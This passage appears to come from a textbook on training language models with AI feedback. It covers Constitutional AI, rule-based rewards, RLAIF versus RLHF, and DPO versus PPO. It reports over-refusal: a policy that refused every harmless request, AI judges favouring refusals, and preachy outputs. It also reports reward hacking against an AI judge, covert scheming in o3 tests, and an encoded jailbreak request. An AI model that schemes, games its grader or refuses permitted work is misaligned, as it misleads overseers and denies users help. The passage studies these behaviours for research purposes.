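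The fine-tuned policy then wrote two new answers to each red-team prompt, and a pretrained language model chose between them using a principle drawn at random for each comparison. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

The label was a probability instead of a simple choice. Suppose that for two answers to the theft question the judge gives the token "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The standard loss for training a reward model on such a soft label is

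$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $p$ is the judge's probability for answer A and $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's. The loss is smallest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 for $p = 0.75$. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the reward model learns to be confident even where the judge was unsure. Soft labels worked much better in Anthropic's experiments.

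In a second version, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This made it more accurate but also pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, because the judge had usually named an answer by the end of its reasoning. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41. Without the limit, the trained policy gave more extreme answers.

The researchers trained one reward model on the judge's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. They then ran reinforcement learning with the same procedure as for the HH models, starting from the policy fine-tuned on revisions.

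When asked about stealing from a grocery store, the finished policy replied that stealing was never okay and could harm store employees and other customers. It suggested assistance programmes, a job or help from loved ones, and ended with "I'm here to support you however I can." The model trained on human harm labels had answered "I'm sorry. I won't respond". InstructGPT's published answer to the same question included bribing or threatening an employee, although Bai and colleagues warn that OpenAI probably chose some of its samples to show bad behaviour.

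| Part of the process | People supplied | Models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | All 32 | None |
| Red-team prompts for revision and comparison | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Answers, critiques and revisions | A few worked examples | All the rest |
| Harmlessness labels | None | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness labels | 135,296 | None |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 965,442 |
| Comparisons of the finished models | 18,409 | None |

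### Less harmful, by a new standard

For the evaluation, crowdworkers wrote their side of a conversation and chose between replies from two different models at each turn. The researchers converted the choices to Elo scores, the scale used to rank chess players. These are Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by about 174, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

The policy fine-tuned on revisions was less harmful than the purely helpful assistant but more harmful than the HH policy trained on human labels, and it was less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning with the judge's labels, the constitutional policy was significantly less harmful than all three, and less harmful than the human-feedback policies at any given level of helpfulness. Having the judge reason before labeling made the policy slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

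However, the source of the labels was not the only difference in this comparison. Anthropic told the evaluators to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones when both were equally harmless, but it had not given that instruction to the workers who produced the HH training labels. The evaluators therefore penalized the HH policy for evasiveness that its training data had rewarded. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, probably because it was growing more evasive. The two policies also had different starting points, since the HH policy began reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model.

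Anthropic also measured harmfulness without the rule about evasiveness. It trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and used it to score 256 answers to each of 64 red-team prompts. By this measure, both the HH policy and the constitutional policy became steadily less harmful during training. A fair test of the labels would have people and a judge model compare the same answers under the same instructions. Google later ran a more direct comparison, in which 88% of answers were harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human ones.

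Human labels had taught the early HH policies to recommend therapy, and model labels also had side effects. Policies trained on them for too long scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red-team prompts. This is the same over-optimisation seen with InstructGPT's reward models, but the policies exploited a different flaw.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

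Bai and colleagues describe their method as using no human labels that identify harmful outputs. This is true of the training pairs, but people still shaped what the policy learned about harm. They wrote the principles and worked examples, and they provided all the helpfulness labels needed to train the assistant that wrote the answers and critiques.

A critic could object that Constitutional AI only moves human judgment from many labels to a few sentences, and from many workers to a few researchers. The label counts support the objection, since each of the 16 comparison principles governed about 11,400 labels on average. A careless phrase in one principle could therefore do as much damage as thousands of careless labels. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and they think a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

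The best reply is that people can read a principle and argue with it. Nobody could have found the problem with the HH data by reading 44,000 comparisons, because each label could look sensible by itself. Anthropic noticed only when trained policies began to behave oddly. Anyone who reads the constitution can see the instruction to make answers suitable for children and ask whether adults want it. Principles are also quick to fix. When policies became preachy, the researchers reworded some principles to discourage answers that were "preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive" and had the judge label the pairs again, which seemed to help.

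A readable principle doesn't determine how the judge will apply it, though. "Choose the less harmful response" gives the judge almost no guidance on what counts as harmful, so it relies mostly on what it learned from its pretraining text. The researchers tested models as judges on 438 comparisons with known answers. Models with 52 billion parameters came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, but only when they reasoned before answering. According to Lambert, judging became dependable when GPT-4-class models arrived, which were larger and came later.

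The reply is therefore a stronger argument about repair than about who should have authority. Outsiders can criticise a published constitution, but only the developer can change it. Bai and colleagues also warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy models whose behaviour people have not observed closely.

### Rules as yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's researchers tried to give the judge less discretion. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that a deployed product needs much more detailed policies than "choose the response that is less harmful". They began with a policy that assigned each kind of request one of three treatments. For example, the model should firmly refuse to give criminal advice, decline requests about self-harm with empathy, and comply with harmless requests on sensitive topics, such as classifying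 a hateful text.

They then broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "uses judgmental language". A judge model estimated the probability that each statement was true. A weighted sum of these estimates was added directly to the reward during PPO:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i$$

$R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human helpfulness labels, $\phi_i$ is mostly the judge's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Constitutional AI first trains a reward model on the judge's choices. Here, the judge instead grades the policy's new answers during training, so no information is lost in an intermediate dataset.

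To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, including a perfect one and some flawed ones. For every pair in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, they minimised

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal at 0.5 and instructions for a crime at 2.0. The loss reaches zero only when the refusal's total score is at least 1 higher, so the rules must add at least 2.5 more to the refusal's score than to the instructions' score. There are only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop.

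The method needed human labels for only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the judge's prompts. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents it as a way to avoid extensive human data collection, but this applies only to the safety data, since the helpfulness reward still relies on human preferences. The judge also has to be capable. Average accuracy on the 518 answers was 44% for the smallest judge and 94% for the largest, and policies trained with weaker judges refused more harmless requests.

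For comparison, the team trained a second model on human safety labels. Experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7, following detailed guidelines. A third model had only helpfulness training. Researchers who knew the safety policy well then graded answers from all three without knowing which model wrote them. The test used 283 requests that the models should answer and 70 that they should refuse.

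| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The rule-trained policy clearly has the highest F1, but the policy with no safety training also scores higher than the one trained on human labels. F1 weights needless refusals and unsafe answers equally, and a developer worried about serious misuse might not. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chats, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged 4.8% of the rule-trained policy's answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% for human labels and 14.3% for no safety training. Compared with human labels, the rules greatly reduced needless refusals but led to some additional unsafe answers.

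The human-label policy in the table was a second attempt, after the first refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests included a badly rated refusal, so refusals won about three times as often as they lost across the safety data. This imbalance caused the over-refusal even though the safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues corrected it by adding refusals from a hand-written list of about 50 as losing answers. As with the HH dataset, the bias came from which comparisons people had collected, so checking individual labels would not have revealed it.

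Rules can also correct human data already in use. When the researchers added their rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels, a smaller policy's needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the method since GPT-4. Mu and colleagues expect it to work better for tasks with clear requirements than for subjective ones such as judging an essay. Two later open training projects, Nemotron and Olmo 3, nevertheless extend rubric rewards to general tasks.

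### Teaching the policy its own rules

In both methods described above, only the judge is given the rules, and the policy learns them only indirectly, from rewards and examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method for teaching the rules to the policy directly. OpenAI developed it for its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer.

Training starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. OpenAI puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the prompt and has the model reason about a request and answer it. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model has to learn the rules to reproduce reasoning that refers to them, because they are no longer in the prompt. Reinforcement learning follows,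 with a reward model that again has access to the policy. People write the policy but don't label any of the answers or reasoning.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request, written in a simple letter-substitution code, for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The o1 model decoded the message, identified the encoding as a trick in its reasoning, recalled the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refused. A policy that had only learned to refuse requests resembling its training examples might not have refused this one.

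OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to attempts to get around safety training, and XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more attacks without refusing more harmless questions. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from learning the rules and how much from being able to reason.

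A later experiment isolates the method's effect better because it compares the same models before and after training. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, researchers taught versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming (roughly, hiding what they are doing to pursue some other aim). Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

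Some of that drop may have occurred because the models had become better at recognizing tests, and rare but serious failures remained. The measurements also depend on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning. With Constitutional AI, a reader could inspect the principles but not how the policy used them. A model that cites its rules seems to show how it uses them, but it does so only if its written reasoning is what led to its answer.

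## Google's direct test of AI against human labels

Anthropic's constitutional policy and its human-feedback policy differed in more than the source of their labels. Google ran a cleaner experiment in 2023. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had a model relabel existing preference pairs, keeping the instructions and both answers the same. They trained one policy on the original human labels and another on the model's labels, then asked people to compare their outputs.

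### Three tasks, one set of answers

The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation and replying harmlessly. Both dialogue tasks used Anthropic's HH dataset, with over 40,000 training pairs each.

The summaries came from OpenAI's earlier project. Reddit users often end a long post with a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million such posts down to 123,169, keeping only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would matter less. Their labellers compared pairs of summaries, some written by OpenAI's models and some by the posters. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. Two labellers agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Google used about 92,000 of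 these comparisons.

The judge was PaLM 2 L, a large language model that Google had trained to follow instructions but had not trained with reinforcement learning. The policies and reward models were all PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller version. Google trained the SFT policy for summaries on the posters' own TL;DRs and used the general instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS as the SFT policy for dialogue.

### From prompt to soft label

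For each pair of summaries, the researchers gave the judge the post, the two candidates, and definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked it to explain which summary was better. They added the explanation and then "Preferred Summary=" to the prompt, and used the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" as a soft label, as in Constitutional AI.

The order of the two summaries affected the AI's verdict. When the researchers swapped them, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, and PaLM 2 XS did so in 56%, nearly always the second. Random guessing would do so in 50%, so the smaller model's verdicts contained little information about the summaries. This position bias was common among early AI judges. Of the three models tested in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), only GPT-4 gave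 consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases.

Google countered position bias by labeling every pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. If the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.65, which trains the reward model toward a score gap of 0.62 between the two summaries. If the judge always gave 0.9 to the first summary, A would get 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5 and a target gap of zero. Averaging therefore makes a purely positional label uninformative instead of wrong, but it also weakens labels where the judge had a real preference.

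The researchers chose the prompt for each task by measuring the AI's agreement with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. Asking the AI for an explanation usually improved agreement, but worked examples helped only with harmlessness. With the best prompts, the AI agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among OpenAI's labellers and researchers, but this comparison favours the AI because they had kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was very confident, and those are presumably easier. Because the prompts were chosen using human labels, the policy trained on AI labels still depended on some human labelling.

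### REINFORCE in place of PPO

Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels, then optimised the policies with REINFORCE, a method from 1992 that is simpler than PPO. The policy writes an answer $y$ to an instruction $x$, the reward model scores it, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - V(x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The baseline $V$ is a value function like PPO's, so the term in brackets is the advantage in its simplest form. If an answer gets a reward of 0.7 where the baseline predicted 0.9, training makes its tokens less likely. Without a baseline, the same reward would make them more likely.

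REINFORCE has no probability ratio or clipping, so its loss doesn't limit the size of an update. A KL penalty still kept the policy near the SFT model. Both policies used REINFORCE, so the choice of algorithm can't explain a difference between them, but the results might not carry over to PPO.

### An even result, except on harm

For each item, three people ranked the policies' answers without knowing how Google had trained the policies. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy named. The adjusted figures estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

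| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between RLAIF and RLHF in these two tasks was statistically significant. For harmlessness, raters judged each reply separately. They rated 64% of the SFT policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF policy's and 88% of the RLAIF policy's. RLAIF's advantage over RLHF on this task was statistically significant.

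The even scores are surprising because the reward models were not equally good at predicting human choices. On held-out summary pairs, the one trained on human labels matched human choices 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. The gap was wider for helpfulness (76.0% to 67.8%). A second comparison suggests that this measure is a poor predictor of the finished policy's quality. A reward model trained on labels from a simpler prompt matched human choices more often (77.9%), yet people preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

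Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A summary policy whose reward model was trained on both beat the SFT policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same test, a difference that could be due to chance. In its equal-cost experiments, *Human or Synthetic?* also found no gain from mixing the two.

To test whether the AI labels worked only because the judge was much larger than the policy, the researchers had PaLM 2 XS label the summaries. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, but the resulting policy still beat the SFT policy 68% of the time, which was not significantly worse than the 71% achieved with the large judge. Averaging over both orders of the summaries probably helped, since it would have left many of the small judge's labels near 50%, where they do little harm.

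### Scoring answers during training

A reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, so its scores may become less reliable as the policy's answers change. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". In their summary task, this mismatch existed from the start, because the reward model learned from OpenAI's summaries but scored PaLM 2's.

Their alternative, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge reads each new answer and grades it from 1 to 10. The score is the average grade, weighted by the judge's probability for each one:

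$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the grades 7, 8 and 9. The score is 1.4 + 4.0 + 2.7 = 8.1. The researchers then rescale scores to run from −1 to 1. If the mapping is linear, 8.1 becomes 2 × (8.1 − 1)/9 − 1, or about 0.58. Taking only the most likely grade would give 8 whether the judge gave more probability to 7 or to 9.

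With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, direct RLAIF beat the SFT policy 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. It also beat the policy trained on the same judge's pairwise labels 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues credit fresher scores and the removal of an intermediate model. Position bias could be another reason, because the order of answers can't affect a judge that grades them one at a time. In the dialogue task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy improved by learning from its own grades. However, the judge has to run on every answer throughout training, which takes a lot of compute if the judge is very large.

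A policy can exploit the judge even when the scores are fresh. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers knew the true answers but did not use them for training. The reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the accuracy of the policy's solutions fell after peaking at 72.6%. The judge never changed, so the policy must have moved towards wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

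They reduced the problem by training the same model to also act as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, since the judge favored longer critiques.

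This is consistent with Google's earlier result. Lee and colleagues chose their final policies from several saved versions, using an AI judge's win rates and their own reading of about a dozen examples, which would have helped them avoid versions that had gone wrong. Their RLHF policy therefore also depended partly on an AI judge.

### How much the even scores establish

The experiment is good evidence that, for these answers and this policy, replacing human labels with AI labels reduced human approval little or not at all. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of label are equivalent, because all the comparisons together used about 2,000 rated items. If 500 of those went to one comparison, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true win rate from about 46% to 54%.

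Length accounts for much of the improvement over SFT on summaries. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, RLHF summaries 161, and SFT summaries 132. Adjusting for length removes more than half of each policy's lead over SFT. The adjustment may go too far, because a longer summary can be better if it covers more of the post. But length can hardly explain the even score between RLAIF and RLHF, whose summaries were almost equally long.

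The small policy is a more serious limitation. PaLM 2 XS may have been unable to write much better summaries with any labels, so better labels might have made no visible difference. A weak starting point can also make reinforcement learning look more useful than it is. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers consistently matched or beat RLAIF. Google's summary policy was first trained on Reddit users' own summaries, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' 79% of the time. Lee and colleagues didn't fine-tune a policy on PaLM 2 L's summaries, so they can't tell whether PaLM 2 L would have been more useful as a writer than as a judge.

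Summaries and friendly replies are also tasks that a judge can assess mostly from the text alone. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to label answers to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, including mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Its labels were right for 78% of open questions but only 56% of mathematics pairs and 48% of multiple-choice pairs. Human raters preferred the PPO-trained policy's answers 58% of the time, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The new policy's answers won comparisons because their style had improved, but new errors made some of them unacceptable. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, for example, the policy added a long and partly inaccurate commentary.

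Satisfaction fell by 11 answers out of 240, which could partly be chance. But the average benchmark score also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4. When the researchers gave the judge correct answers for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, satisfaction rose to 65.0% and the benchmark average held steady. They had no policy trained on human labels, and GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards. Even so, their results show why a win rate alone is not enough. Google's raters ranked summaries and helpful replies but did not record whether each was acceptable.

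The harmless rate has the opposite weakness, because it does not measure whether a reply was useful. A policy that refused every request would score close to 100%, and Lee and colleagues did not report how often theirs refused. Their judge might well have encouraged refusals, since the first example in its harmlessness prompt gives "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" as the acceptable reply to a question about embezzling money.

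Other AI judges do favor refusals more than users do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) analyzes 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama 3 70B did. Users also declared more ties, which lowers their figure relative to the models'. Without ties, the figures are about 14%, 38% and 32%. For refusals on technical grounds, such as lacking current data, the win rates were much closer, at 26%, 31% and 27%.

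But those users wanted their questions answered, while the people who labelled the HH data were looking for harm and had already rewarded evasion. PaLM 2 may have favoured refusals even more strongly than the crowdworkers did, or it may have labelled more consistently. Distinguishing these explanations would require both policies' refusal rates on harmless and harmful requests.

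## Fourteen preference datasets under DPO and PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a single 13-billion-parameter model on 14 preference datasets drawn from human judgments, websites and model outputs, then compared DPO with PPO on five of them. They covered far more data than Google, which tested one small policy on three narrow tasks, but their controls were weaker. Google kept the answers fixed and changed only the labels, whereas most of these datasets also differ in their instructions and answers, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that one kind of labeller is better.

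### DPO in a few lines

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, written here in full:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

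$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is intractable, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one instruction, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives

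$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big)$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer. To get an answer's log-ratio, divide its probability under the policy in training by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and the rejected answer one-twentieth as likely. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start. DPO weights each pair by the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, that the rejected answer is preferred. For this pair the weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, so the next update will be weaker.

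The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 give the same loss as any other pair with the same difference, although both answers have become less likely than before. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be ones nobody has compared. With PPO, the policy would produce some of those answers during training and the reward model would score them.

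*Direct Preference Optimization* reported results at least as good as PPO's, with almost no tuning. It left open how well a DPO policy would handle unfamiliar inputs compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward model.

### One model, fourteen datasets

Ivison and colleagues started with Tülu 2 13B, the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. They trained it with DPO on each dataset and ran 11 benchmarks, which they grouped into six categories and averaged. The 14 datasets include two versions of UltraFeedback with different scoring methods. The table leaves out four datasets with averages between 56.9 and 57.2.

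| Dataset | Labels from | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, by aspect | Model | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Model | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
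| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Model | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Users | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Users | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

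The best synthetic dataset beat the best human one by 2.9 points. Size doesn't explain the gap, since HH has more than twice as many pairs as UltraFeedback, and cutting HH to UltraFeedback's size lowered its average only to 57.8.

About 85% of UltraFeedback's gain over the SFT model came from truthfulness and instruction following, which were graded mostly by models. Trained classifiers graded TruthfulQA, a method that had already overstated InstructGPT's progress. GPT-4 judged two of the three instruction-following tests and had also labelled UltraFeedback, so some of the gain could come from matching GPT-4's preferences. Factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point of one another across datasets, which suggests that training on preference pairs changed how the model answered much more than it changed the model's factual knowledge.

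### UltraFeedback and scoring by aspect

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and had each write an answer. They included models of different sizes from the same family so that a similar style would appear in both good and bad answers. Otherwise, a reward model could learn to recognise style instead of quality.

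GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each grade and explaining each score. The answer with the higher average wins. For example, an answer with scores of 5, 2, 3 and 5 averages 3.75 and loses to one that scores 4 on all four criteria, even if the first makes a better overall impression.

This method beat a single overall score by 0.7 points in the DPO experiment. In Cui and colleagues' own tests, reward models that used aspect scores matched human choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for overall scores. However, GPT-4 graded all four answers together when scoring by aspect, and one at a time when giving overall scores. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that grading the answers together may have made its standards more consistent, so the advantage might have little to do with scoring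 by aspect.

A difference of 0.7 is also close to what chance can produce. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for their PPO policy trained on UltraFeedback, but an appendix gives 61.7 for the same setup, which is 0.5 lower.

Scoring answers by aspect may help human data too. People scored HelpSteer's answers this way, and the dataset nearly matched HH with about one-seventeenth as many pairs.

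UltraFeedback kept its lead over HelpSteer on newer models. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on five open datasets and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. UltraFeedback beat HelpSteer by 1.0 points on Llama and 1.4 on Qwen, but TuluDPO, a newer mixture, beat UltraFeedback by 2.6 and 1.2. The researchers also scored every pair with an independent reward model, which scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of the pairs in each of these three datasets. The rest aren't necessarily labelling errors, because the reward model is sometimes wrong too.

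### The same answers with two sets of labels

AlpacaFarm comes closest to a like-for-like comparison because the same model answered the same set of instructions for both versions. Training on GPT-4's labels gave an average score of 56.9, and training on human labels gave 56.2. The 0.7 gap could again be chance, and the GPT-4 version had twice as many pairs. Both averages are close to the SFT model's 56.8. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model, so training on even the chosen ones may have done little to improve a stronger 13-billion-parameter model.

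Dubois and colleagues had run their own comparison with PPO, training a LLaMA 7B model and measuring how often crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The win rate was 44% after SFT, 50% after PPO on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% after PPO on human labels. Labels from the simulated annotators with random flips gave 43%.

The 5-point lead for human labels is about twice its standard error. But the judges came from the same small group of crowdworkers who had labelled the training pairs, so the policy had learned its graders' preferences, including one for longer answers. The benchmarks on which GPT-4's labels did slightly better relied partly on GPT-4. In both experiments, the labels did better when the judge resembled the labeller. Google's raters found no difference on summaries or helpful dialogue, so these results give no good reason to think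 either source is better in general.

### What Chatbot Arena users vote for

Ivison and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties and conversations with more than one turn. Training lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes, but raised it to 93.1 with Anthropic's HH dataset. People labeled all three datasets, but only the workers who labeled HH had been looking for harm.

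Ivison and colleagues infer that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Another possibility is that the policy learned to stop refusing, since Pasch found that Arena users rarely vote for ethical refusals. The safety score can't distinguish the two explanations because it combines a test of toxic text with a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that look similar.

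Across the five categories other than safety, the 2023 Arena votes produced an average of 52.2, compared with 51.1 for HH and 49.8 for the SFT model. That would make Arena 2023 the best of the six human datasets, so the ranking depends heavily on how much weight safety gets.

### PPO against DPO on the same pairs

To compare DPO and PPO, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and PPO's policy generated responses to the same instructions. Each cell gives the DPO score followed by the PPO score.

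| Dataset | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 56.7 / 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 | 54.7 / 55.9 |
| HH | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 | 57.8 / 57.9 |
| Nectar | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 | 58.4 / 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback, by aspect | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 | 61.0 / 62.2 |
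| PPO's mean lead | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on each of these five datasets, and its overall lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. The choice of data mattered much more, since with DPO the best dataset beat the worst by 6.3 points.

PPO's safety gain over DPO comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena 2023. On each of the other four datasets the difference was under one point, and DPO was ahead on three of them. On the Arena data, both methods made the model less safe than it had been before training, but the drop under PPO was roughly half that under DPO.

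Something similar happened in coding, where the SFT model had scored 45.1. DPO lowered this to 43.5 on average and PPO raised it to 46.4, so more than half of PPO's lead came from avoiding DPO's decline. But PPO also missed some of DPO's gains. On Nectar, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points and lowered coding by 6.1, while PPO raised truthfulness by 3.5 and coding by 0.5.

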